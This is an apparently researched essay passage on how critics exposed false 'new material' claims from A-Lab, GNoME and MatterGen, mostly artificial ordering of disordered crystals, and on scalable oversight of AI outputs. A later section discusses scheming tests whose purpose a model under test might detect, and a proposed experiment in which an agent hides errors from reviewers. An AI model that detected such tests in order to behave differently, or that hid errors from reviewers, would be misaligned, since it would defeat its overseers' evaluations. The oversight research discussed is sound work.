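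The same reasoning worked for other targets. In Mg₃MnNi₃O₈, ordering should raise a peak near 18.4° from 33% to 59% of the height of the strongest peak. A-Lab's ordered model greatly overestimated this peak. In Zn₃Ni₄(SbO₆)₂, one of the seven partial successes, ordering should produce a very strong peak at 17.9°, but the measured pattern doesn't have it.

### When the pattern could not decide

Diffraction was much less informative for some other claims. Ordering the magnesium and nickel in MgTi₂NiO₆ creates no new peaks and changes the heights of existing peaks only slightly. In Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃, the prediction put tin and antimony on separate sites, but the two elements differ by a single electron, so the ordered and disordered crystals have almost identical patterns. Chemists had reported the disordered version in the 1980s. For MgV₄Cu₃O₁₄, the peak that would reveal ordering would be at 9.3°,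 but A-Lab's measurements started at 10°.

In these cases the critics showed that the A-Lab team had no evidence that the product was ordered, but they did not show that it was disordered. Leeman and colleagues put the burden of proof on whoever claims a new material, and preferred the known compound when both explanations fitted the data. This rule is sensible where chemists have already made a disordered compound of the same composition and furnace temperatures favour disorder. Still, the count of 24 includes some claims that the data contradict and others that the data neither confirm nor rule out, and the A-Lab team later stood by most of its identifications.

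### The same error in GNoME

GNoME's output consisted of computed structures, so Cheetham and Seshadri had no powders or diffraction patterns to examine. They began with the first 250 of 2,047 entries in the GNoME Explorer, a public selection with full structural details. Many of the formulas no longer looked exotic once Cheetham and Seshadri treated similar elements as interchangeable.

The entry Tb₁₆Ho(ErIr₄)₃ multiplies out to Tb₁₆HoEr₃Ir₁₂. Terbium, holmium and erbium are all rare earths, so if Ln stands for any rare earth, the formula is Ln₂₀Ir₁₂, which simplifies to Ln₅Ir₃. Chemists have reported compounds of this type for virtually every rare earth. In the terbium version, two edges of the unit cell measure 10.905 ångströms and the third 6.299. The predicted crystal has nearly the same cell, at 10.92 and 6.38. The prediction adds an arrangement of the three rare earths on separate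 sites, which is very unlikely in a real crystal.

This first reading was a search for obvious problems, so it can't show how common they are. The authors then picked ten at random from the full list of 384,870 entries and found a matching known structure in the ICSD for each. In nine cases the known structure had a different symmetry, usually a higher one. For example, Hf₄Ir₈N₄NbZr₁₁ reduces to the known Zr₄Ir₂N if hafnium, niobium and zirconium share sites.

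Ten out of ten is striking, but the sample is small. If 26% of the list had no known counterpart, a random sample of ten would still miss all of those entries about 5% of the time. At the usual 95% confidence level, the list could therefore contain up to about 100,000 such entries. A compound with a known structure can also be new, since a new combination of elements can adopt a familiar arrangement. The sample is therefore better evidence of how often GNoME's structures resemble known ones than of its error rate.

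The third check covered the whole list. Crystallographers sort crystals into 230 space groups by symmetry. Many of these groups have a centre of symmetry, a point through which every atom can be reflected onto an identical atom on the opposite side. When a calculation puts different elements on otherwise equivalent sites, it often destroys this symmetry. A list full of artificial orderings should therefore contain too many low-symmetry crystals.

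The four most common space groups in GNoME's list all lack a centre of symmetry. Cheetham and Seshadri say these groups make up about 34% of the list, though the counts in their table add up to 35%. In the ICSD, only one of the 24 most common groups lacks a centre of symmetry, and it accounts for 1% of structures. The two most common ICSD groups each account for about 8% of structures there, but make up only 1.6% and 0.7% of GNoME's list.

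These figures don't depend on which entries the critics chose to read, but they don't show which entries are wrong. Real crystals can lack a centre of symmetry, and some lose symmetry as they cool towards absolute zero, the temperature DFT assumes. The authors saw no sign of symmetry loss from cooling in the entries they examined.

Song, Law and Cheng (2026), in *Autonomous discovery of new structure-plausibility laws for explainable and rapid crystal diagnosis*, also attribute the excess to artificial ordering. They had AI agents generate and test about two million candidate rules for telling plausible crystals from implausible ones, and eight survived. One rule limits the number of distinct kinds of site to two thirds of all sites. Artificial ordering tends to break this rule because it makes equivalent sites distinct. About 8% of the experimental crystals used to set the limit also break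 it, so a violation is a reason to look more closely but doesn't prove an error.

### Turning the pattern into a screen

A program that learns which elements tend to share sites can work through 384,870 formulas, too many for a chemist to rewrite by hand. Johannes Margraf's group at the University of Bayreuth and its collaborators trained such a program on 118,684 measured crystal structures from the ICSD, all recorded at room temperature and normal pressure (Jakob, Walsh and colleagues, 2025, *Learning Crystallographic Disorder*). In 35% of these structures, different elements shared a site.

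The program's only input is a compound's formula. It represents each element as a list of numbers that describe its chemical character. A neural network then combines these lists, weighted by how much of each element is present, to estimate the probability that at least two elements share a site. On structures held back from training, the network was right 90% of the time. Always answering "ordered" would have been right 65% of the time, and a simpler rule based on the pair of elements most likely to mix was right 75% of the time.

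Jakob and colleagues then applied the network to a later release of GNoME's list, which has 554,054 entries. The network classed 84% of them as probably disordered at a probability cutoff of 50%, and 80% at a cutoff of 70%. The equivalent figures for the Materials Project, excluding compounds also in the ICSD, were 47% and 39%.

The reliability of the 80% figure depends on the false-alarm rate. With the stricter cutoff, the network wrongly flagged just under 5% of the ordered crystals in its ICSD test. If that rate held for GNoME, at least 79% of the list would have to be disordered to produce so many flags. But most of GNoME's compositions are unlike those in the training data, and the researchers warn that this makes the estimate quite uncertain. Still, GNoME would contain no more disorder than the ICSD sample only if the false-alarm rate were at least 69%. An error that large is possible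 on unfamiliar chemistry, but the other checks gave no evidence of one.

GNoME's compounds tend to contain more elements, but this explains only part of the difference between the databases. *AI-Driven Expansion and Application of the Alexandria Database* (2025) controls for it by comparing only three-element compounds. The network still flagged 59–65% of GNoME's, compared with 35–39% of those in Alexandria, another large database of computed crystals.

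The network's results also matched much of what the experts had found by hand. It flagged nine of the ten random GNoME entries, and 16 of the 23 A-Lab products that Jakob and colleagues counted as having a known disordered version. It also flagged MatterGen's one laboratory product, TaCr₂O₆, whose disordered form chemists first made in 1971. But it missed the other seven A-Lab products (30%), so it can't replace the experts' search.

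Other programs automate different parts of that search. *Navigating Order-(Dis)Order Family Trees via Group-Subgroup Transitions* (Yamazaki, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes one that takes an ordered prediction, works out which disordered crystals it could derive from, and looks for them in the ICSD. This gives a reviewer a specific known compound to compare with the prediction, whereas the neural network gives only a probability. The program and the critics' earlier manual search together found known disordered parents for 22 of 35 A-Lab products, including three parents that the manual search had not listed.

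Yamazaki and colleagues also compared programs that generate crystals. Those with built-in symmetry rules were two to four times less likely to produce ordered versions of known disordered crystals. This fits the explanation that artificial loss of symmetry caused many of the false discoveries.

*Dara* (2025) describes software that analyses diffraction patterns by searching all plausible combinations of known compounds and running a Rietveld refinement on the promising ones. If several explanations fit, the software reports all of them and leaves the choice to a person or a further measurement. It automates the step that Leeman and colleagues found missing from A-Lab's analysis.

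A laboratory test of the neural network followed in November 2026. In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) tried to make 34 predicted three-element compounds from Alexandria, the Materials Project and a third database. They melted the elements together in an electric arc and examined the products by X-ray diffraction. The network had given 14 of the compounds a disorder probability above 50%, and the researchers counted none of those 14 as a success. Nine appeared to form a disordered version of the predicted crystal, although the ordered model fitted the data equally well for three of the nine.

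The result supports using the network as a filter, but the sample was small and contained none of A-Lab's complex oxides or phosphates. Arc-melted samples also cool quickly, which can preserve disorder that slower cooling would remove. But when the team heated two of the disordered samples at 1,000 °C for a week, the predicted order still didn't appear.

### Why repetition helps

A calculation shows how much the shared cause helped the critics. Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 claims, 100 of them wrong, and a critic has time to read 20 chosen at random. Suppose also that 80 of the 100 errors share one recognisable feature, such as two very similar elements on separate sites.

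The chance that a given claim lacks the signature is 0.92, so the chance of meeting it at least once in 20 readings is about:

1 − 0.92²⁰ ≈ 0.81

A critic who reads 20 claims has an 81% chance of seeing at least one of the 80 errors that share a cause. If their signature is easy to search for, the critic can then screen the remaining claims and find all 80. If all 100 errors are different, reading 20 claims turns up two on average and provides no way of finding the other 98.

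The benefit falls quickly as the shared cause becomes rarer. If only eight of the 1,000 claims had the signature, the critic would need to read about 190 for the same 81% chance of encountering it. A critic who notices the signature only half the time also has a lower chance, 56%, of spotting it in 20 readings.

A-Lab was a much easier case than this example. Two thirds of the 36 claims lacked evidence of ordering, so a chemist who could recognise the problem and read any five claims at random had a 99.8% chance of seeing it at least once. The remaining claims were few enough to check by hand. For GNoME, the critics could describe the signature in chemical terms, but they needed a trained classifier to estimate how much of the list it affected.

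A successful screen also makes the next round of review harder. Removing the 80 related errors leaves 920 claims, of which 20 are wrong for unrelated reasons. A critic who reads another 20 claims has only a 36% chance of coming across an error. If developers learn to filter out disorder before they publish, their catalogues will contain fewer errors, but the remaining ones will be harder for outsiders to find.

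### The errors nobody caught

The published critiques cover only the errors that critics were able to find, so they can't show what share of all errors these were. A method that is very good at finding one kind of mistake can also make that kind seem more common than it is.

The experiment by Di Gianluca and colleagues gives a rare view of other kinds of error, because the team tried to make every compound on its list, whatever the neural network predicted. Of the 26 attempts that failed, 12 had a disorder probability below 50%. In nine of those 12, the sample separated into a mixture of other phases. The researchers suggest that the databases were missing a competing compound, the computed energies were wrong, or the temperature or speed of the reaction decided the result. A reviewer looking only for disorder would have passed all 12. The proportion isn't an estimate for any whole database,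 because it depends on how the team chose its targets, and one of its three lists had excluded compounds with a high disorder probability.

Comparing two reviewers' findings can sometimes show how much both missed. Ecologists count fish this way, by tagging one catch, releasing it, and seeing how many tagged fish turn up in the next. For the A-Lab products, the critics' manual search listed ICSD parents for 19 compounds, and the program by Yamazaki and colleagues found parents for 21. Both found parents for 18 of the same compounds. If the searches were independent, the estimated total would be 19 × 21 / 18, or about 22, which is the number they found between them, so they apparently missed none.

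But the total leaves out MgCuP₂O₇. Chemists reported a disordered version of it in 1990, and Leeman and colleagues cite that report, but the compound isn't in the ICSD. Both lists depend on that database, so their agreement is no evidence about compounds missing from it. Two human experts with the same training, or two AI reviewers trained on the same data, could agree just as closely and still miss the same things.

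Some errors would escape any number of reviewers using the same instrument. In Al₈FeCo₇, one of the 34 compounds from the laboratory test, iron and cobalt differ by a single electron. If they were ordered, the extra diffraction peaks would be at most 0.04% as strong as the main one, and the ordered and disordered models fit the measurements equally well. Di Gianluca and colleagues listed the sample as disordered but stated that it could equally be the predicted crystal. If they had announced a new ordered compound, a critic using their diffraction data could have called the claim unproven but could not have shown it was wrong.

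## What a reviewer must know, and outputs that no reviewer covers

The critics of A-Lab and GNoME could exploit a repeated error because they knew chemistry that most readers of the papers didn't. The dispute over MatterGen's one laboratory product, the oxide TaCr₂O₆, shows more exactly what a critic needs to know. Mikkel Juelsholt, a chemist at Humboldt University in Berlin, worked from the diffraction data that the MatterGen team had released. In *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions* (2026), he argued that the compound was not new and that the team had not made it in the proportions they reported.

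### Catching one error

Juelsholt had to know some old papers. In 1971 chemists described an oxide with equal numbers of tantalum and chromium atoms, and in 1972 another group published its structure. The oxide has the structure of rutile, a common form of titanium dioxide, with the two metals sharing sites at random. MatterGen's product is also a rutile with shared sites, but the team reported twice as many chromium atoms as tantalum atoms. Written with two oxygen atoms per formula, the known compound is Ta₀.₅Cr₀.₅O₂ and the reported product is Ta₀.₃₃Cr₀.₆₇O₂. Their unit cells differ by 0.6% in height and by less than 0.1% in width.

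The two published structures look different at first because the oxygen atoms around each metal atom seem to lean in opposite directions. Juelsholt noticed that a 90-degree turn about the vertical axis makes the structures coincide. The published coordinates also look different, because crystallographers list one oxygen atom and derive the others from the crystal's symmetry, and the two groups happened to list different atoms. The MatterGen team listed an oxygen atom at (0.197, 0.197, 0.5), in fractions of the cell's edges. After the turn, the 1972 structure has one at (0.205, 0.205, 0.5). The 0.008 difference is smaller than the measurement uncertainty.

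To explain the remaining difference in composition, Juelsholt needed to know how a Rietveld refinement can go wrong. Atoms in a crystal vibrate, which weakens the diffraction peaks, especially at wide angles. The refinement program represents this vibration with a number for each atom, the atomic displacement parameter. In the MatterGen team's refinement these numbers were zero, which is physically impossible because it would mean that the atoms don't move at all. The program also adjusts the share of tantalum to match the heights of the peaks, so it compensates for a wrong vibration value with an error in the share of tantalum.

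Juelsholt repeated the refinement with the known compound as the starting model and obtained Ta₀.₄₃Cr₀.₅₇O₂:

| | MatterGen team | Juelsholt |
|---|---|---|
| Tantalum's share of the metal atoms | 0.33 | 0.43 ± 0.02 |
| Chromium oxide (Cr₂O₃) impurity, by weight | 2% | 10% |
| Atomic displacement parameters | Zero | Above zero |
| Misfit between model and data (χ², ideally 1) | 3.6 | 1.5 |

Counting atoms can't decide between the two refinements, because each set of figures is roughly consistent with itself. If the starting powders contained two chromium atoms for every tantalum atom, as the target formula requires, any chromium that ends up in the impurity is missing from the main crystal. Tantalum should then make up about 0.345 of the metal atoms in the main crystal with 2% impurity, and about 0.40 with 10%.

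Juelsholt's composition is also uncertain. To get realistic displacement values, the refinement needed a correction for the instrument, which the team had not described. Juelsholt accepts that the result may be wrong and suggests measuring the sample again. Fixing the displacement values at about a tenth of the fitted ones changed the tantalum share only slightly, from 0.43 to 0.41. But Juelsholt also states that the product is closer to the known compound than to the target, and the midpoint between the two is 0.417, so that statement holds at 0.43 but not at 0.41.

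The claim that the compound isn't new depends less on the exact figure. Juelsholt concedes that nobody had reported the composition Ta₀.₃₃Cr₀.₆₇O₂ before, and that chemists disagree about whether a new point in a known series of mixtures counts as a new material. Juelsholt would count such a composition as new if nobody had considered the mixture before, or if the exact composition gave a better property. Chemists already knew that these oxides keep the rutile structure from pure chromium oxide up to a tantalum share of about 0.65. The target bulk modulus was 200 gigapascals, and the team's figure for its product was 169. The half-and-half compound, known since the 1970s, is closer to the target, with a reported value of 181.

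Juelsholt also argues, less convincingly, that if MatterGen could predict hardness, it should have proposed the harder known compound. But the team had asked for a particular bulk modulus, not the highest possible one, and was looking for new compounds. Among MatterGen's other public predictions, Juelsholt found only some iron-based oxides that were also likely to be ordered versions of disordered crystals, and the MatterGen team had already said they probably were.

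### How the checks missed it

The 1972 structure was in the reference data that the team used to test whether a prediction was new. MatterGen's training data also included three computed versions of the half-and-half compound, each with the metals on separate sites.

In *Nature*'s published *Peer Review File*, one referee cited the critique of A-Lab by Leeman and colleagues and objected that a crystal is not new just because it is missing from a database. In response, the team added disordered crystals from the ICSD to the reference data and wrote software to recognise when a predicted ordered crystal was a version of a known disordered one. This satisfied the referee, but the software still classified TaCr₂O₆ as new.

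Juelsholt suspects that the software could not handle different ways of choosing the unit cell. The difference in composition may be a simpler explanation. A crystal with twice as much chromium as tantalum isn't strictly an ordered version of one with equal amounts, so a program that requires the proportions to agree would find no match, however the unit cell was chosen. A chemist who knows that the two metals mix over a wide range would still see the crystals as members of one family. Peng and Zhong similarly conclude from the case that a system needs to recognise when an ordered prediction only approximates a disordered compound that chemists already know.

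Four referees read the MatterGen paper, and one came close to the problem. In an oxide, the metal atoms' positive charges must balance two negative charges per oxygen atom, so TaCr₂O₆ needs twelve positive charges. One tantalum atom and two chromium atoms usually supply only 5 + 3 + 3 = 11. The referee objected that tantalum would need a charge of 6, which is not stable. The team then used X-ray photoelectron spectroscopy, which can distinguish atoms by their charge, and found chromium with charges of both 3 and 4. They replied that an equal split would balance the formula. The referee answered that a charge of 4 is uncommon for chromium, and the team pointed to CrO₂, a well-known rutile in which chromium has that charge.

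TaCrO₄ has equal numbers of tantalum and chromium atoms, and their usual charges of 5 and 3 exactly balance the oxygen's eight negative charges. The referee who objected was one step from identifying this known compound. The team's measurement doesn't rule out Juelsholt's composition either, since that composition would need about a quarter of the chromium to have a charge of 4.

The same referee did recognise an old compound, Cr₂MoO₆, among the targets that the team had failed to make. Chemists had made it at high pressure in 1978, but the team's software had classified it as new because it was missing from the ICSD. The database couldn't have revealed that case, but it did contain the known tantalum compound, which none of the four referees named. Another referee asked whether an equation in the appendix lacked a minus sign. None of the reports mentions the zero displacement values, although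 Juelsholt considers checking such values essential when reviewing any crystal structure.

*Nature* had found capable reviewers, but nobody applied the right knowledge when it was needed. A search for previously reported oxides of tantalum and chromium would have been most useful before the team chose its targets, while a crystallographer could check the refined values only after the measurement. Searches for known compounds also need to cover more than a database. Di Gianluca and colleagues mention another group that made 7 of 16 compounds from a database of predictions and reported that chemists had already described six of the seven.

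The MatterGen team does not appear to have published a reply. Juelsholt did not contact them before publishing, so they may have an unpublished explanation for the zeros.

### Expert intuition and real surprises

The tantalum oxide was an easy case in one respect, because somebody had known the answer since the 1970s. An AI system more capable than its reviewers may also propose something that nobody has seen. Reviewers then have to judge the proposal by general rules, and can mistake a real discovery for nonsense.

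Cheetham and Seshadri rejected GNoME's TbSmF₃₀ partly because it breaks the usual rules of valence, which limit how many atoms of one element can bond to another. Terbium and samarium usually have a charge of +3 each, so together they can balance six fluoride ions. That leaves 24 fluorine atoms, enough for 12 molecules of fluorine, a gas that boils at −188 °C. Robert Palgrave, one of the critics of A-Lab, said in 404 Media's *Is Google's AI Actually Discovering 'Millions of New Materials?'* that most high school students could tell that another of DeepMind's predictions, H₂O₁₁, didn't look right. DeepMind replied that it stood by all the claims in the GNoME paper.

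Both formulas contain a large excess of an element that is normally a gas. Cheetham and Seshadri suspect that the calculations handle gases badly, so the same fault may have produced both. The experts therefore knew a rule that the predictions violated and had a plausible explanation for the error.

Leading experts had both of these when they wrongly rejected quasicrystals. In 1982 the materials scientist Dan Shechtman passed a beam of electrons through a rapidly cooled alloy of aluminium and manganese. The electrons formed a pattern of sharp spots with tenfold symmetry, meaning that it looked the same after a turn of 36 degrees. Crystallographers had a proof that no crystal could do this. If a pattern repeats regularly in space, a turn by an angle θ can leave it unchanged only if 2 cos θ is a whole number. The value is whole for 60, 90, 120 and 180 degrees, but it is about 1.618 for 36 degrees.

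Linus Pauling, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, argued that Shechtman's sample consisted of ordinary crystals that had grown together at angles. Such groups, called twins, are common and can give a false impression of symmetry. Pauling held this view until his death in 1994, even though other laboratories had by then grown larger and more perfect quasicrystals that twinning couldn't explain. Shechtman received the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 2011.

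The proof was correct, but it applies only to patterns that repeat. The experts had wrongly assumed that only a repeating solid could produce sharp spots. An expert who rejects a surprising result should therefore ask what assumptions the rule depends on. For TbSmF₃₀, the main assumption is that crystals at ordinary pressure don't hold large amounts of molecular fluorine. That assumption is based on the known fluorides, so a new fluoride could in principle overturn it.

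But Shechtman had a measurement that others could repeat, while TbSmF₃₀ has only a calculation of a kind that may be unreliable for gases. It is reasonable to reject the fluoride unless somebody makes it. We also can't use quasicrystals to estimate how often experts wrongly reject discoveries, because people remember quasicrystals for turning out to be real, and few remember the bad ideas that experts rightly dismissed.

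A very low error rate among experts' rejections can hide the loss of most real discoveries. Suppose an AI system makes 10,000 strange predictions, of which 10 are correct. If experts reject 99% of the false ones and nine of the 10 correct ones, more than 99.9% of their rejections are right.

Other AI systems may not be much better at recognising surprises, since they also learn from what chemists already know. *New Crystal Structures Hide in Plain Sight* (2026) reports a test on two crystals with new structures, GdNiSn₄ and LuNiSn₄. The researchers used MatterGen to generate 10,000 candidate structures for each composition. None matched the real crystal, even under very loose criteria. A second program, DiffCSP++, also produced no match at the standard tolerance, even though the researchers had supplied the symmetry and the kinds of site the atoms occupy. The MatterGen test was strict, because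 the researchers didn't let the atoms settle into low-energy positions before comparing. But a reviewer who relied on these programs to check which structures were plausible would have found no support for two real ones.

### Knowledge split among specialists

In 1982, most crystallographers lacked the idea of a pattern that is orderly but never repeats, though it already existed elsewhere. The mathematician Roger Penrose had described tilings of this kind, and the crystallographer Alan Mackay had shown that such a pattern could produce diffraction spots with tenfold symmetry. When knowledge is split between people like this, no single reviewer can confirm an answer, although each may be able to rule something out.

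*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) describes a way to use such partial judgements. A cardiologist who can't diagnose a patient may still be sure that the illness isn't a heart disease. The method uses many such rejections to estimate how often an AI system is right, without anyone knowing all the correct answers.

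The method works on multiple-choice questions with one specialist for each option. For every question, the organisers ask a randomly chosen specialist whether that specialist's option is correct. A "yes" gives them the answer, while a "no" rules out only that option. They then count how often the AI system chose an option that the specialist had rejected.

Suppose there are K options and the system's true accuracy is A. When the system is right, a reliable specialist never rejects its answer. When it is wrong, the rejected option is equally likely to be any of the K − 1 wrong ones, so it is the system's choice with probability 1/(K − 1). Among questions where the specialist said no, the share of the system's answers that specialists rejected, r, is therefore on average:

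r = (1 − A) / (K − 1)

Rearranging gives the accuracy:

A = 1 − (K − 1) × r

With five options and 6% of answers rejected, the estimate is 1 − 4 × 0.06 = 0.76, or 76%. The paper's formula uses the 94% of answers that were not rejected and gives the same result (4 × 0.94 − 3 = 0.76).

A rejection contains less information than a correct answer, so the method needs more rejections. Under Yin and colleagues' formula, one correct answer is equivalent to 1 + (K − 2)/A rejections, where K is the number of options and A is the accuracy. That is about five rejections in this example, and 71 with 16 options and an accuracy of 20%.

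Yin and colleagues tested the arithmetic on standard sets of exam-style questions with known answers. They took 300 rejections from each set, or 120 from GPQA, a small set of difficult science questions, and ran each test three times. They also tried combining correct answers for some questions with K − 1 times as many rejections for others. The ± figures show how much the three runs varied.

| Questions | Accuracy using every correct answer | Estimate from rejections alone | Combined estimate |
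|---|---|---|---|
| Professional and academic (MMLU-Pro) | 78.0% | 77.0% ± 12.5 | 78.0% ± 1.6 |
| Medical licensing (MedQA) | 92.7% | 92.7% ± 1.5 | 91.9% ± 1.1 |
| Science (GPQA) | 59.5% | 59.2% ± 3.8 | 65.1% ± 1.4 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 44.2% | 48.4% ± 10.8 | 44.9% ± 3.8 |

The estimates from rejections alone were close on average but sometimes varied widely between runs. The combined estimates were steadier, although the one for GPQA was nearly six points too high. On a task of sorting medical abstracts by disease category, the combined estimate was 69.7%, compared with 70.4% from correct answers alone.

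Yin and colleagues also used rejections to improve AI systems. Two existing programs, ADAS and AFlow, search for better ways to organise the steps a language model takes to answer a question. Using rejections as their measure of success, both programs found arrangements that outperformed hand-designed ones on three sets of questions. The researchers tried the score with and without the correction for the number of options, and reported whichever version did better.

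No specialists took part in any of these experiments. A program produced the rejections from the known answers, so every rejection was correct. The results show that the formula works with reliable specialists, but the experiments didn't test how reliable cardiologists or crystallographers would be.

### When the specialists share a blind spot

Yin and colleagues acknowledge that real experts may give biased or uncertain answers and point to variants of the method that allow for such errors. A shared blind spot is especially serious because it can make the estimate too low or too high.

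Take the example with five options again, and suppose that the specialists share a blind spot on one question in ten. On those questions, the specialist for the correct option fails to recognise it, so all five would say no. Whatever the AI system answers, a randomly chosen specialist rejects that answer one time in five, which the formula turns into an accuracy of 1 − 4 × 0.2 = 20%. Now suppose the system gets all of the blind-spot questions right and 76% of the others. Its true accuracy would be 78%, but the estimate would be about 70%, which is too low because the system knows answers that the specialists don't.

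The opposite happens if the specialists and the system make the same mistake. Suppose the specialist for a wrong option accepts it, the specialist for the right option rejects it, and the system also chooses the wrong one. Nobody rejects the system's answer, so the formula treats it as correct. True accuracy is now 68%, but the estimate is 78%.

Asking more questions makes either estimate more precise but not more accurate. The organisers could detect the first problem by putting some questions to all five specialists, because nobody would claim the answer. This wouldn't detect the second problem, because one specialist would say yes and four would say no, just as they would if everyone were right. Only a specialist with different knowledge, or a test that doesn't depend on the specialists, could reveal the error.

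Multiple-choice questions also miss problems that people can find only by combining what they know. Yin and colleagues suggest using the method to find software faults, with each engineer ruling out one component. But if the fault lies in how two components work together, each engineer could truthfully rule out their own. Juelsholt's critique required combining two kinds of knowledge. An expert on old oxides might have noticed the compound from 1972 but dismissed it because its proportions were different. An expert on refinement might have rejected the zeros without knowing that a similar compound existed. The case against the discovery became strong once one person saw that the zeros made the difference in proportions doubtful.

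### Errors unlike human ones

Reviewers sometimes have the necessary knowledge but don't think to use it. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that AI agents doing safety research will make mistakes that human researchers wouldn't, and that reviewers may overlook these mistakes even when they are easy to correct.

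Their example is an agent that writes a test for scheming, meaning the pursuit of a hidden goal. The agent might name the file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. A person probably wouldn't do this. Less obvious clues could also reveal the purpose, since language models can sometimes recognise who wrote a text from details that a human reviewer wouldn't check.

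The materials disputes give this argument mixed support. Few chemists would have proposed H₂O₁₁, or put three nearly identical rare earths on separate sites, but experts recognised both errors quickly because they broke familiar rules. The mistake that *Nature*'s referees missed was the zero displacement values, which were in the team's own refinement, not in MatterGen's output. So whether reviewers catch an error can depend on whether it appears where they normally look, and not only on how unusual it is. Still, we can't tell from the disputes how many strange errors went unnoticed, and chemists had decades of rules for judging a crystal, while reviewers of AI safety research have far fewer rules to rely on.

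### Arguments that nobody can follow

Bowkis and colleagues also consider research that people can't evaluate even with unlimited time. A future AI system might justify a safety method with concepts that humans don't have, or with rules of thumb drawn from patterns in vast amounts of data. Adding more specialists wouldn't help if none of them could follow the argument, because someone has to understand at least part of it to find a mistake in any of it.

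MatterGen didn't pose this problem, because reviewers don't need to understand the reasoning behind a conclusion if they can test the conclusion separately. Nobody could fully explain why MatterGen's network proposed TaCr₂O₆, but Juelsholt didn't need an explanation. The output was a crystal structure, which a chemist could compare with known compounds and with a measured powder. In mathematics, a proof-checking program can likewise confirm a proof that no person has followed.

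That test is too dangerous for some conclusions. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of deciding whether a powerful AI system is safe to release. Researchers can't release it where it could do serious harm and wait to see what happens, so they have to rely on indirect evidence and arguments about what that evidence means. Breaking a long argument into smaller questions may help, but some of those questions will still call for judgements on which experts disagree.

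Bowkis and colleagues support these concerns with examples and reasoning, but they haven't measured how often such errors occur. One experiment they propose would begin to measure this. One team would instruct an AI agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another team, with AI help, would try to find them. Because the first team would know where the errors were, the experiment could show which kinds reviewers miss.

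## How the disputes ended and whether science corrected itself

Critics identified the main faults in the A-Lab paper within weeks, but *Nature* took more than two years to publish a correction.

| Date | Event | Days since publication |
|---|---|---|
| 29 November 2023 | *Nature* publishes the A-Lab paper | 0 |
| Within days | Robert Palgrave posts doubts on X | A few |
| December 2023 | Gerbrand Ceder, who leads A-Lab, replies on LinkedIn | Up to 32 |
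| 8 January 2024 | The critics post a preprint | 40 |
| 7 March 2024 | The journal *PRX Energy* publishes the reviewed critique | 99 |
| 19 January 2026 | *Nature* publishes the authors' correction | 782 |

The critics caused little of this delay. Seven researchers prepared the preprint, *Challenges in high-throughput inorganic material prediction and autonomous synthesis* (2024), in under six weeks, and the peer-reviewed version by Leeman and colleagues came out 59 days later. The other 683 days, 87% of the total, passed after that.

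In December 2023, Ceder replied with further data, which VentureBeat described as evidence that the products contained the right ingredients. According to Chemistry World, he also wrote that the team had never intended to replace the process of materials discovery with AI agents.

Evidence that a sample contains the right elements varies in strength. A measurement averaged over a whole powder will detect them all even if nothing has reacted, because the starting materials contained them. A measurement on a single grain can show that the elements ended up in the same crystal. Neither measurement shows whether each element has its own site, and the critics' most common objection was the lack of evidence for such ordering.

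Ceder's group also argued that A-Lab could quickly prove that a substance can be made, leaving human chemists to improve the recipe. Leeman and colleagues rejected this as well, writing that in at least 40 of the 43 cases the data could equally support the conclusion that A-Lab had not made the predicted compound.

### What the correction changed

*Author Correction* addresses novelty and identification separately. On novelty, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explained that they had meant "new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science". They revised the text and replaced "novel materials" in the title with "inorganic materials".

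The team re-analysed the diffraction patterns by hand and concluded that A-Lab had correctly identified the target compound in 36 of its 40 reported successes. They called the other four inconclusive because X-ray diffraction alone couldn't show whether the target was present. Independent reviewers assessed the new analysis for *Nature*.

The original count was 41, not 40. The team removed one compound, Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, because they had mistakenly included it in the training data. The critics had already objected that chemists had reported a disordered version of it in 1970. The reported success rate fell from 41 out of 58 (71%) to 36 out of 57 (63%).

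The team's explanation about novelty is hard to reconcile with the original paper, in which they said they knew of no earlier synthesis reports for 52 of the 58 targets. That claim concerns the scientific literature, not what the platform had seen before. In the correction, the team blamed "misinterpretation" of their claims. Leeman and colleagues had rejected this defence almost two years earlier, writing that even if the materials were new to A-Lab, a title and abstract announcing novel materials were highly misleading.

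### Four success rates from the same experiments

The critics and the A-Lab team started from the same 17 days of experiments and arrived at very different success rates:

| Who counted | What counted as a success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A-Lab team, 2023 | The original analysis found the target | 41 of 58 (71%) |
| A-Lab team, 2026 | Manual re-analysis confirmed the target | 36 of 57 (63%) |
| Leeman and colleagues | The product was the predicted compound, even if already known | 3 of 58 (5%) |
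| Leeman and colleagues | The product was the predicted compound and nobody had reported it | 0 of 58 (0%) |

The original 41 also included the seven partial successes, in which the target made up less than half of the powder.

Most of the gap between 63% and 5% comes from disagreement over what A-Lab had to make. One of its products, InSb₃Pb₄O₁₃, is an oxide of lead, antimony and indium. The Materials Project had predicted a crystal with indium and antimony on separate sites, but in 1985 chemists had reported a compound with the same composition in which the two elements share sites at random. The unit cell's edge is 10.5892 ångströms in the known compound, and the equivalent length in A-Lab's structure file is 10.5845, a difference of less than 0.05%.

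Indium and antimony atoms differ by only two electrons, so the ordered and disordered crystals give almost the same X-ray pattern. A good match can show that an oxide with the right basic structure formed, but not how the indium and antimony are arranged. This can count as a success if the target is defined by its composition and basic structure, but there is no evidence that A-Lab made the predicted arrangement.

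Leeman and colleagues argued that the arrangement is too important to ignore, because ordered and disordered oxides can differ in how they conduct electricity or respond to magnets. They also noted that this product and four others from A-Lab belong to the same family as Naples yellow, a pigment whose variants the ancient Egyptians used.

The A-Lab team's broader standard makes sense as a test of the laboratory's planning. If the software chooses ingredients and a temperature that produce the right composition and basic structure, the recipe has largely worked, even if the atoms are disordered. But such a result only weakly supports a claim to have discovered the predicted crystal, because often only the predicted order distinguished that crystal from a known one.

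For a few compounds, the two sides disagree about more than definitions. The team originally counted KBaPrWO₆ as a success, but the critics considered its fit too poor to mean anything. A broader definition of the target can't resolve that disagreement. The team must either have found a better fit by hand or moved the compound to the inconclusive group.

### How many compounds might still be new

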